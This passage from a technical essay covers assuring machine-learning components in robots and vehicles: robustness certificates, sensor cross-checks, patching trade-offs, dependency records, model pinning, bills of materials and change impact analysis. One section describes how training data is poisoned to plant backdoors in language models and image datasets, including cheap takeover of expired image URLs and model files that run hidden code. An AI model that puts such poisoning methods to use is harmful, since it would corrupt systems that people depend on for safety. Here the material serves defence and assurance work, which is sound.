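Adversarial training adds altered images to the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust network for ImageNet classifies 78.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 62.1 percent when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. The best ordinary network reaches 91.0 percent on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the robust networks still score 8.5 percentage points lower on unaltered images, on average, than ordinary networks of the same design.

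For a pedestrian detector, the extra everyday errors could easily increase the total number of injuries. The 62.1 percent is also only a test result, and a stronger attack might lower it.

Certified robustness, like the verifiers' proofs for image classifiers, guarantees that no change to the input below a given size, called the radius, can alter the answer. One approach limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. For example, if a network's score is 0.5 above the point where its answer would flip, and the score can't change by more than the image does, then no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

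In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. In their best results on ImageNet, accuracy falls quickly as the radius increases.

| Certified radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Randomised smoothing can certify an existing network without changing its design. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. If σ is the amount of noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that give this answer, the radius is:

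R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, and p must be above one half. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires 61 percent of the copies to agree, and a radius of 1 requires 97.7 percent. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1 percent certified accuracy at the smaller radius, with 2,000 runs of the network per image. A camera with 10 frames a second would therefore need 20,000 runs a second. With up to 100,000 samples per image, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image, according to *RRISE* (2026).

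Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed for the certificate to one, or 51 including the choice of answer, by weakening the guarantee. In their main example, the system may approve a wrongly changed answer in up to 5 percent of cases, averaged over the images it meets. This average covers any small change an attacker makes, but it again assumes that the original scenes arrive by chance, which a defence against attackers needs to avoid assuming. Somebody who can choose which junction to attack can look for a scene where the system approves a wrongly changed answer.

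Even the strict certificates cover only very small changes. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, a change of size 1 spread evenly alters each value by less than one of its 255 steps. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that shifts every value by half its range makes a change of size about 17, which none of these certificates would cover. For a car, this kind of certified robustness is useful evidence about the network, but it does not address the threat of an altered stop sign.

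### Cross-checks, authentication and separation

When a system compares readings from different sensors, an attacker has to fool more than one. For example, a sticker that hides a parked van from a camera doesn't change the van's radar echo. An engineer can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the sensors' failure rates, because an attacker can target both sensors at once. But attacking both takes more equipment, more skill and more precise timing, which lowers the attack's feasibility rating.

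A cross-check also tolerates small differences, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. Suppose a car compares the distance travelled as measured by satellite navigation with the distance measured from its wheels, and accepts a difference of 1 percent. At 20 metres per second, false satellite signals could shift its position by 0.2 metres every second without raising an alarm. After a minute the error would be 12 metres, enough to put a stop line on the wrong side of a junction. Comparing the position with fixed landmarks on a map would stop the error from growing unnoticed.

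To authenticate messages between components, the sender adds a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong code. A counter in the message lets the receiver reject a valid command that an attacker has recorded and replayed. Longer codes are harder to guess. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values, so an attacker sending 1,000 guesses a second would succeed about once every 4.7 hours. With a 64-bit code, it would take more than 500 million years on average. A receiver that uses short codes should therefore block a sender after a few failures.

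But authentication proves only where a message came from. A camera can sign a perfectly genuine picture of a false stop sign.

Network separation keeps attackers away from the components that could do the most harm. In 2017, attackers gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, later named Triton, caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down. The attack could have done more damage because it had reached the equipment meant to protect the plant. A hard-wired pressure switch has no network connection for attackers to use. CISA recommends that plants send data to AI systems through a staging area that records what passes through it. It also recommends that operators add attacks on the AI to their threat models and incident plans.

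### When the checker shares the attacker's target

Containment works against attacks as well as defects, because a checker can catch a bad command whether it was caused by fog, a training error or an attacker's sticker. In the Simplex experiment, for example, the rover stayed under control during a simulated attack. Engineers can therefore use much of the same architecture for both purposes.

This protection fails if one attack reaches both the checker and the learned component. If both use the same lidar, a false gap in its data can hide an obstacle from both, however simple and well verified the checker is. The second call in Samarakoon's experiment had a similar weakness, because the model checking the plan received the same picture with the same note. Other shared targets are less visible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that redundant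 parts may share software, communication, calibration or power. For security, the team should also check for shared passwords, signing keys and computers that install updates.

An attacker may also try to trigger the fallback. False lidar echoes could make a checker brake on a motorway, where a sudden stop is dangerous, and repeated memory errors could force a plant into manual control. In both cases the checker would be working as designed. The joint analysis therefore has to treat deliberate triggering of the fallback as a hazard. Possible remedies include confirming an obstacle with a second type of sensor before braking hard, and moving to the side of the road instead of stopping in the lane. Each remedy has a drawback. For example, waiting for confirmation also delays braking for a real obstacle.

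### Patching without losing the safety case

When researchers publish a security weakness, security engineers want to fix it within days. Safety engineers want to revalidate the system before anyone changes it, because a patch can introduce a new fault or slow a program that has to meet a deadline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* supports their caution and warns against presuming that evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change.

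UN Regulation 155 requires car makers to deal with threats within a reasonable time, while UN Regulation 156 requires them to assess whether an update affects the approved vehicle's safety.

Leaving the software unchanged can also be unsafe. IEC TR 63069, a technical report on combining functional safety and security, recommends that safety engineers assess a safety function on the assumption that its security measures work. Once somebody finds a serious weakness, that assumption is false, which weakens the existing safety case. The risk of waiting must then be compared with the risk of releasing a patch before it is validated. Suppose the weakness gives attackers a 0.1 percent chance per day of causing an injury, an unvalidated patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an equally serious one, and validation would remove the patch's risk. If validation takes 60 days, waiting carries a risk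 of about 6 percent, so immediate release is better. If it takes 10 days, the risk of waiting is about 1 percent, so waiting is better.

In practice, teams rarely know these numbers, and the daily risk can jump when attack software becomes public. The calculation still shows why shortening validation helps both sides.

Engineers can also avoid some of the conflict by putting the parts that need frequent patches, such as internet connections and entertainment software, in a separate partition. Patching them then requires evidence that the partition still isolates them, but not a new test of the brakes. If the weakness is in the safety function itself, the operator can first reduce exposure by closing a network connection, lowering the permitted speed or switching off the affected function. CISA advises plant operators to agree with suppliers in advance on when they can disable AI features,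 and to test AI systems away from production equipment first. Switching off a feature needs its own safety assessment, because people may depend on it.

A weakness in a learned component is harder to patch than one in ordinary code, because retraining also changes how the component handles inputs unrelated to the attack. The robust networks in Bunzel's comparison were usually less accurate on ordinary images. If somebody discovers a sticker that makes a detector miss stop signs, the manufacturer can respond quickly with conventional measures, such as slowing the car wherever the map shows a stop sign. The retrained detector should go through the full process for a new model.

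## Recording what the system depends on

A team can put a changed model through the full process only if somebody notices the change. Suppliers update cameras, libraries and base models for their own reasons, and the first sign of an update may be that the machine behaves differently. A dependency record lists each of the system's dependencies and a way to notice when it changes.

One example is a warehouse robot that carries shelves along aisles where people also walk. A laser scanner and a conventional safety controller stop it for anything at shin height. The scanner covers only one flat plane, so a bought-in vision model looks for obstacles the scanner misses, such as a forklift's raised forks, and for people further ahead. The robot slows down for both. Staff also type notes such as "aisle 7 closed until noon", and a language model on a cloud company's servers turns the notes into changes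 to the robot's map.

### Filling in the record

1. Follow the safety function from the sensor to the brakes and list every part that handles the signal, including settings such as confidence thresholds.
2. For each part, ask what its makers built it from and with which tools, then ask the same about each answer. If a supplier won't say, write "unknown".
3. Follow the model's output downstream and list everyone who uses it. Access logs are more reliable than memory for this.
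4. For each entry, write down the exact version, the supplier, how the team would notice a change, and whom to tell.
5. Rebuild the system from the record alone, run the original and the copy on the same pictures, and compare the answers. A large difference suggests that the record is missing something, while a tiny one may be ordinary numerical variation between runs.
6. Update the record with every release and keep the old versions.

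Several entries below use a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The version numbers are invented.

| Dependency | Version and supplier | How the team would notice a change | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | Set 6, 48,000 pictures; labelling contractor | Hash of the set; second labelling of a random sample | Model team, safety engineer |
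| Base model | Detector 3.1, training data unknown; vision supplier | Hash of the file; supplier's notice | Model team, safety engineer |
| Fine-tuning | Run 112, last layers only; own team | Training log compared with the approved settings | Safety engineer |
| Preprocessing | Cropping and resizing code, revision 41; own team | Reference pictures that must come out identical | Model team |
| Inference library | 2.8.1; open-source project | The build stops if the version differs | Software and model teams |
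| Compiler and its settings | 14.2; chip maker | Reference pictures run on the robot's own chip | Software and model teams |
| Driver | 9.4; chip maker | Robot reports the version at start-up | Software team |
| Chip | Board revision C; chip maker | Part number checked on delivery | Hardware team, safety engineer |
| Camera, lens and mount | Model K2, 4 mm lens; camera maker | Daily picture of a printed target | Maintenance and model teams |
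| Map | 3 November edition; site manager | Laser scans that disagree with the map | Robot operators |
| Hosted language model | Dated version; cloud company | Same test notes every morning; supplier's notice | Operators, safety engineer |
| Speed controller (uses the output) | 5.0, acts on scores above 0.6; own team | Change request | Controls team, before any new vision model |
| Traffic planner (uses the output) | 7.2; fleet-software supplier | Access list for the detection data; supplier's notice | That supplier, before any new vision model |

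An entry that relies only on a supplier's notice is weak, because the supplier may forget to send one or may not consider the change important. Hardware entries need attention too, because if a board is out of stock, a purchasing clerk may order an "equivalent" one without realising that the vision model depends on the original.

The term "fine-tuning" is too vague for a record because it can mean updating all of a model's parameters, updating only some layers, or training a small add-on, as Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They classify 48 ways of altering a trained model, and a good entry would answer five of their questions: what changed, why, with what data, for how long, and how much of the model it affected.

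### Changing anything changes everything

The record is harder to use because, in machine learning, a change to one row can affect more than its own part of the robot's behaviour. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Their principle, drawn from experience at Google, is "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

When a model combines several inputs, training sets the weight of each according to what the others contribute. If the values of one input shift, or the team adds another, retraining may change all the other weights. For example, if nearly everyone in the robot's training pictures wears an orange vest, the model may rely heavily on orange. The team then adds a depth camera and retrains. The new model relies more on depth and finds more visitors without vests, but it may miss a worker in a vest behind a plastic curtain,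 where depth readings are poor. The colour camera has not changed, but the model now gives its picture less weight. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to training settings and to how developers select the data.

The principle is too strong if taken literally. A frozen network gives the same answers even if its training set later changes, and many library updates don't affect the robot's calculations. The principle describes what may change, so the team still has to work out what to re-test.

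Corrections for another model's errors are particularly dangerous. Suppose the vision model places people 0.5 metres too close, which makes the robot slow down too early, so the controls team adds 0.5 metres to every distance. When the supplier later fixes the error, the robot becomes more dangerous because it treats a person 2 metres away as 2.5 metres away. When several such corrections build up, improving any one part can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They recommend building the correction into the original model or paying for a separate one.

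Combining models can cause a similar problem. A new detector may make fewer errors but share more of them with the other detector in a voting system, so the vote gets worse.

Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. The robot might log how many people it sees in each aisle, and the building team might use that log to switch off lights in empty aisles. If a new model counts only people within 10 metres, the lights could go out while somebody is on a ladder at the far end of an aisle. Asking around may not uncover such a use, so the robot's team should restrict access to the log and require each user to register.

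A model can also depend on inputs it hardly needs. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company keeps both old and new product numbers as inputs. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model fails on products for which it still used them. Sculley and colleagues suggest regularly testing the model with each input left out in turn and removing those that add little. The paper doesn't measure how often any of these problems occur, but it is easy to check a particular system for each of them.

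### The same model with worse answers

The software around a model can change how the model behaves even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how infrastructure faults degraded the answers of its Claude language models in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers made the fault worse, and two days later it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour. Some users were affected more because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

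The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault involved a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable next token, or piece of text. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With certain models and numbers of simultaneous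 requests, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Small tests are also likely to miss a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests. If the fault occurs at random, there is a 45 percent chance that it won't appear in a test of 100 requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, it would affect about eight. If half of those answers were wrong as a result, the score would drop by 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

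Anthropic wrote the account itself and doesn't say in it how much worse the answers were. The account concerns language models on large clusters of chips, but a robot's vision model is also compiled, so the robot team should test the compiled model on the real chip, with debugging off and the normal workload. The record should also list every workaround, with the reason for it and a test that engineers must run before removing it.

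### Pinning a version

A hosted model can change without any action by its users. Suppliers often offer both dated versions, called snapshots, and a moving alias, a name that always points to the supplier's current choice of version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that the model's parameters, built-in instructions and safety filters can all change without notice behind an alias. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions in 2024.

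Pinning a model means naming one snapshot and switching to another only through the team's own approval process. This prevents the model from being replaced without the team's approval, but the supplier can still change the servers, compilers and settings used to run it. Anthropic's faults would have affected even a customer who had pinned the model. The supplier may also withdraw the snapshot, leaving the team to approve a replacement in a hurry.

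A team has more control over a model it can download, because it can run the model on its own machines. The team should store its own copy, since the publisher may update or remove the original. Pinning has drawbacks here too. Sculley and colleagues point out that frozen versions go stale and that maintaining several at once takes work. A pinned library also keeps any security holes it has.

A daily check can reveal some changes to a hosted model whose pinned name stays the same. The robot team might send the model the same 200 notes every morning and compare its map changes with the approved ones. If an update alters 2 percent of answers at random, the check has a 98 percent chance of catching it on the first day. If it alters 0.1 percent, the chance is 18 percent, and repeating the same notes the next day adds little. Because the check can miss changes, the robot must stay safe when the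 hosted model is wrong. Conventional software could let the model close an aisle but require a person to reopen it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When somebody discovers a security hole in a library, a program can search the lists for every product that contains that library. The main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

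In August 2025, CISA published a draft of what such a list should contain, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA wrote with agencies from many countries, has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component, including its producer, version, hash and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the list itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool. The list should include components of components, and each new version of the software should have a new list. The list's author must also distinguish information that nobody could find from information that the author is withholding. This distinction helps a safety team because a supplier may agree to reveal withheld information under a confidentiality agreement.

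These fields suit ordinary software better than learned components, whose behaviour also depends on training data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional elements for AI. They include hashes of models and datasets, the methods used to collect and label the data, the original model if the current one is a fine-tuned version, and links to a hardware list. The elements are voluntary, and the group says that a list is not enough without tools that connect it to warnings about weaknesses.

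Both documents are meant for cybersecurity, so a safety team has to add details such as how the camera is mounted, which score makes the robot slow down, and whom to tell before a change. CISA notes that hosted software can change so often that sending a new list each time could overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

Many suppliers could not complete these lists today. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The metadata listed a base model for only 29.6 percent of them, though some models have none, and training datasets for only 7.1 percent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Fewer than a third of each group traced a model's ancestry beyond its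 immediate parent. Only about 7 percent of the invited publishers and 5 percent of the invited software builders took part, so the true shares could be quite different.

### Poisoned data, tampered models and the limits of signing

An attacker can also cause an upstream change through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns harmful behaviour. Often this is a backdoor, where the behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

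*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested data poisoning on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model's output useless, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, so adding more clean data gave no protection. The experiment doesn't show how many pictures it would take to poison a pedestrian detector, or how many documents a more subtle backdoor would need.

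According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million images, for roughly $60. The dataset is a list of web addresses, so the attacker can poison it by taking over expired addresses and replacing their images after the curators have looked at them. A reviewer who checked 1,000 images at random would have only a 10 percent chance of seeing one of the roughly 40,000 the attacker controlled, and might not recognise it.

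An attacker can also tamper with the model file. Files in some common formats can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged for this or other weaknesses. They found 22.1 percent of these models in public code, across 5,040 projects. YOLO11, an object detector that a robot maker might well choose, was the flagged model most often used as a base, with 100 models fine-tuned directly from it. In the usage patterns they extracted from 817 projects, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from.

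These figures measure exposure rather than successful attacks. A file can be flagged without anyone having tampered with it, and code can mention a model without loading it. The most-mentioned flagged model was one that Hugging Face provides for software tests. The lack of checks is still a concern for a robot maker, because malicious code in a model file could reach other programs on the same computer, including the checker.

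Signing protects against some of this. The supplier uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The supplier can also sign a provenance statement, which records the data, code and machines that produced the model. The robot should verify the signature before it opens the file, since opening the file may itself run hidden code.

| What happened upstream | Would the robot team's checks reveal it? |
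|---|---|
| Somebody altered the file after the supplier signed it | Yes |
| The supplier released a new model under the old name | Yes, if the team had recorded the old hash |
| An attacker stole the supplier's key and signed a bad model | The signature looks valid, but the hash shows that the file is new |
| An attacker replaced web pictures after the curators' review | Only if the curators recorded hashes and somebody compared them before training |
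| Poisoned pictures or wrong labels were already in the reviewed data | No |
| A compiler fault changes how an unaltered model runs | No |
| A cloud company changed a hosted model | No, because the team has no file to check |

A signed bill of materials has the same limit. The signature shows that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but not that the list is complete or accurate.

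Ordinary tests are also unlikely to find backdoors, because a test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. The robot's laser scanner is a better defence against poisoned pictures because it will stop the robot for a person's legs whatever the vision model outputs, but it can't replace the vision model for detecting raised forks.

### What to demand of a vendor

Much of the record depends on suppliers' cooperation, which is easiest to get before signing a contract. In its December 2025 guidance on industrial plants, CISA advises operators to require details of every AI feature, a bill of materials, and a statement of where the supplier hosts its models. Operators should also settle whether the supplier may train on their data and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The supplier should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate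 action, in addition to the usual warnings about security holes.

That last duty would apply if a vision supplier discovered that its detector misses crouching people. It wouldn't clearly cover a planned update that the supplier considers an improvement, and an update of that kind made the robot's distance error dangerous. A buyer should therefore also ask for notice before any change to the model, its training data, its preprocessing or the software that runs it. The notice should describe the change and include the new file's hash, and the old version should stay available while the buyer tests the new one.

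Buyers should also ask how the supplier writes its software. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so even a product with no AI features may depend on a language model.

A small robot maker probably can't get a large cloud company to accept all of this. It can instead choose a model it can download and keep, or give the hosted model only tasks where a wrong answer can't hurt anyone. If a supplier of downloadable software won't announce its changes, the robot maker can compare the hash of every delivery with the hash it recorded and treat any file that differs as a new version.

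## Analysing how far a change reaches

Once a team knows that a file or part is new, it has to work out how much of its earlier safety work still holds, which safety engineers call impact analysis. IEC 61508 defines this as determining how a change to one function or component will affect others in the same system and in other systems. The procedure is well established for conventional software, but it depends on engineers being able to trace a change's effects.

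### Changing 5 mm to 4 mm

Suppose the maker of the machine with the rotating blade wants the motor to stop when the cover rises by 4 mm instead of 5 mm. CASS (2023), a guide for assessing software against IEC 61508, describes the evidence an assessor will expect.

1. Somebody files a request with the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An authorised person approves it.
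2. Engineers trace the change through the requirements, code, tests and documents.
3. They decide which stage of development the work must return to. The 5 mm figure is a safety requirement, so this change goes back to the requirements. If the programmer had simply mistyped the figure, the work would go back only to the code.
4. Named, competent people make the change and re-check the changed module and any others it affects. They then revalidate the complete system as far as its SIL demands. For the blade, this includes new tests at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 mm.
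5. The team records the request, the analysis, the new versions and the results.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the ISO series on functional safety for road vehicles, sets out similar stages of request, analysis, evaluation, implementation and documentation for a change. According to Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, the standard also calls for an impact analysis when a team modifies or reuses a single element. The team has to confirm that the element meets its safety requirements in the setting where it will be used.

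Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 and several similar standards require a change impact analysis but don't explain how to do one. They consider it most important to have traceability, that is, recorded links from each requirement to the code and tests that depend on it. They know of cases where a poor analysis delayed a product by months or years.

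Even in conventional software, some changes can affect the whole program. CASS treats any change to a compiler's optimisation setting as a significant modification, because the compiler processes every line of the program. For a new version of a compiler, CASS suggests rebuilding an earlier version of the application, rerunning all its tests and comparing the results with the old ones.

### When the trace leads everywhere

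Training resembles a compiler in this respect, since any change to its inputs can alter the whole model. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can make a significant difference. For example, suppose a toy model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. Training a large network repeats steps like these many times across all its parameters.

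Adelard concludes that any change to an input of the training process, even correcting a single wrong label, probably requires complete revalidation of the trained model. It also expects that fixing one error will introduce others. It therefore advises operators to consider the cost of re-justification when they design the system, and suspects that this cost will be bearable only for systems with very few expected changes.

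The argument is based on engineers' inability to predict the effects of retraining. Adelard doesn't measure how often a small change does harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already warned that a changed training set makes it difficult to reuse parts of earlier safety assessments. Adelard was less strict in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which expected "some regression testing" to show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old one. The stricter view is easier to defend, because two models with the same score can fail on different people.

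*The missing link* (2021) presents a modular safety case for perception in automated driving, based on limits for how often particular kinds of misperception may occur. These kinds depend on the task, so a new detector doesn't change the structure of the argument or the test sets. The team measures the rates again, and software can recalculate the limits higher up in the argument. The paper describes the impact of a new component as "well localized".

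Both positions require the team to test the whole new detector. They differ on whether the team must then re-examine the planner, the brakes and the rest of the car, or can rely on the new figures instead. The answer depends on whether the figures cover everything those parts need.

### What a contract can promise

Engineers can write down what one part needs from another as an assumption-guarantee contract. The assumption A describes the inputs and surroundings in which the component has to work, and the guarantee G describes its output under those conditions. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run of the system as satisfying the contract if:

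A ⇒ G

A contract requires that if the assumption holds, the guarantee does too. For a statistical component, the contract can require this to be true with at least a stated probability. But every run in which the assumption is false also counts as satisfying the contract, so if the assumption holds in only one run in 100, a component that always fails will still satisfy the contract 99 percent of the time. A team should therefore state the failure rate among the runs in which the assumption holds.

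A contract for a car's pedestrian detector might assume a clean 6 mm lens, a lit street and a speed of at most 20 metres per second. It might guarantee that the detector finds 98 percent of pedestrians by the time they are 48 metres away and returns each result within 100 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues would add the meaning, units and coordinates of each output, how well calibrated the confidence values are, and what the detector reports when it can't determine whether a pedestrian is present. They recommend giving contracts version numbers and updating them along with the model and its data.

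In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give a component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night, because error rates differ between conditions. They tested this on a detector, using 24,650 labelled appearances of people in recorded street scenes. The detector found 65 percent of them overall and 58 percent on rainy nights, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They put the last rate at 25 percent because their formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to prevent extreme estimates from small samples. With only 22 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 45 percent.

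The method depends on knowing the conditions. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the guarantee for fog became too optimistic. Their experiment also covered only one component, and they leave joining contracts along a chain to future work.

### What a contract leaves out

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that individually verified parts can still form an unsafe system if their assumptions don't match. Many published analyses don't state those assumptions, and *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), which reviewed published analyses, found that they often leave the link between perception and safety implicit.

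An explicit contract can still omit something important, such as which errors occur together. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) modelled an automatic braking system from camera to brakes. They gave each detection probability as a range, to allow for limited test data and for changes as the car moves. In their simulations, this model gave cautious safety estimates, while simpler models did not. But it assumes that the detector's output depends only on the car's current state and on noise. It therefore can't represent a detector that misses the same pedestrian in frame after frame, unless the state also includes the cause of the misses, such as a reflective jacket.

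*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) avoids this problem by using perception contracts, which give the set of outputs that perception might produce in each state of the system. Engineers can then try to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane whichever of those outputs occur. The proof allows for the worst combination of errors, so a new component needs only evidence that its outputs stay within the sets. This works for an estimate of lane position that is never off by more than a few centimetres, but not for a detector that sometimes misses a pedestrian entirely. The set would have to include "nobody there" even when a pedestrian is present, so the proof would have to cover a detector that gives that output every time, and no brake controller can be safe with such a detector.

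### A new lens with the same detector

Suppose a camera's supplier replaces its 6 mm lens with a 5 mm one, which has a wider view. Everything now looks a sixth smaller, so a pedestrian 40 metres away appears the same size as one at 48 metres did before. If the detector needs a person to be at least that large, its range falls from 48 metres to 40, which is less than the 43 metres the car needs to stop from 20 metres per second. Any software that estimates distance from a person's height in the picture, and still assumes the old lens, will also judge a pedestrian 40 metres away to be 48 metres away.

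The detector's hash stays the same, so the change can be detected only if the dependency record lists the lens or the contract includes it as an assumption. A contract that required only "a camera with two million pixels" would still appear to be met.

As a quick first test, the team can shrink its old test pictures by a sixth and run the detector on them. If the detector fails, the team can rule out the new lens. If it passes, the team still needs real pictures, because shrinking doesn't reproduce the new lens's blur, glare or distortion at the edges. Collecting them can take longer than testing a new model. In the street scenes that Herd and colleagues used, only about one labelled person in 1,100 appeared in fog at dawn or dusk.

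### A retrained detector with a better average

Suppose instead that the team keeps the lens and retrains the detector, which now misses 1 percent of pedestrians instead of 2. The old test pictures are still valid, so the team can test the new detector on them. The new detector easily meets the contract, but the car can still become more dangerous in several ways.

A radar backs up the camera. The old detector missed 2 percent of pedestrians and the radar missed a tenth of those, so both missed 0.2 percent. The new detector misses only 1 percent, but suppose the radar misses half of those. Both then miss 0.5 percent, two and a half times as many as before, even though the detector's own misses have halved.

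The brake controller ignores any pedestrian reported for fewer than three frames, because the old detector's false detections were usually brief. In 1,000 kilometres the old detector made 200 false detections, only one of which lasted long enough to make the car brake. The new one makes 20 over the same distance, but ten last that long, so the car brakes needlessly ten times as often.

The runtime monitor's limits on values inside the network also come from the old detector, and after retraining the same neurons may respond to different things. If a limit that used to flag 0.1 percent of good frames now flags 2 percent, false alarms rise from 36 an hour to 720. It is worse if the monitor stops flagging real failures, because it then gives no sign of the problem.

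The table lists what happens to the evidence in each case.

| Evidence | New lens, same detector | Retrained detector, same lens |
|---|---|---|
| Camera calibration | Lapses | Stands |
| Claim that the training pictures resemble the car's own | Lapses | Stands for the old pictures; the team must check any it added |
| Detector's results in each condition | Lapse; need new pictures | Lapse; the team can reuse the old pictures |
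| Mathematical proofs about the network | Stand, but only for the inputs they covered | Lapse |
| Limits on image brightness and number of edges in the monitor | Lapse | Stand as a description of normal pictures, but may no longer catch the detector's errors |
| Monitor limits on values inside the network | Lapse | Lapse |
| Safety margins from conformal prediction | Lapse | Lapse |
| Confidence threshold and three-frame rule in the brake controller | Lapse | Lapse |
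| Rate at which camera and radar miss the same person | Lapses | Lapses |
| Tests of a lidar checker that uses no camera data | Stand | Stand |
| Limit on braking force, and tests of the brakes | Stand | Stand |

Adelard is therefore right about the detector and everything that engineers tuned to its output, while the modular position is right about the last two rows, where the evidence never depended on the detector. For the parts in between, the team can use a contract to decide what to re-measure, but it should also test the whole chain from camera to brakes, because the contract may not list every property the other parts use.

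### Safety cases built for change

A real safety case can have hundreds of rows like these, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a tree diagram that divides a top claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence or a stated assumption. If the links are complete, a team can trace them upwards from lapsed evidence to every claim that depends on it.

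Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, add tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence in the tree, so that an engineer can search for everything a change may affect. They also turn evidence into formulas or measurements where they can, so that software can check whether it still holds. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case treats false detections as harmless, on the assumption that whatever is behind the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop. If the required gap is 1 metre and the vehicle behind brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, so the assumption holds. If the factory doubles the speed, the vehicle behind needs 2 metres, and the software can mark the claim as invalid.

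Cheng and colleagues sort changes by the work they cause. If all the evidence still holds, the team only updates the stored values, although it may repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, more data or a better model may restore it. But replacing a detector that draws boxes with one that labels every pixel changes the possible errors, so people have to rework the argument. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype and showed it highlighting a piece of evidence that had become invalid. They don't report how many affected claims the prototype would miss, and it can't find a link that nobody recorded, such as one from the lens to the monitor's limits.

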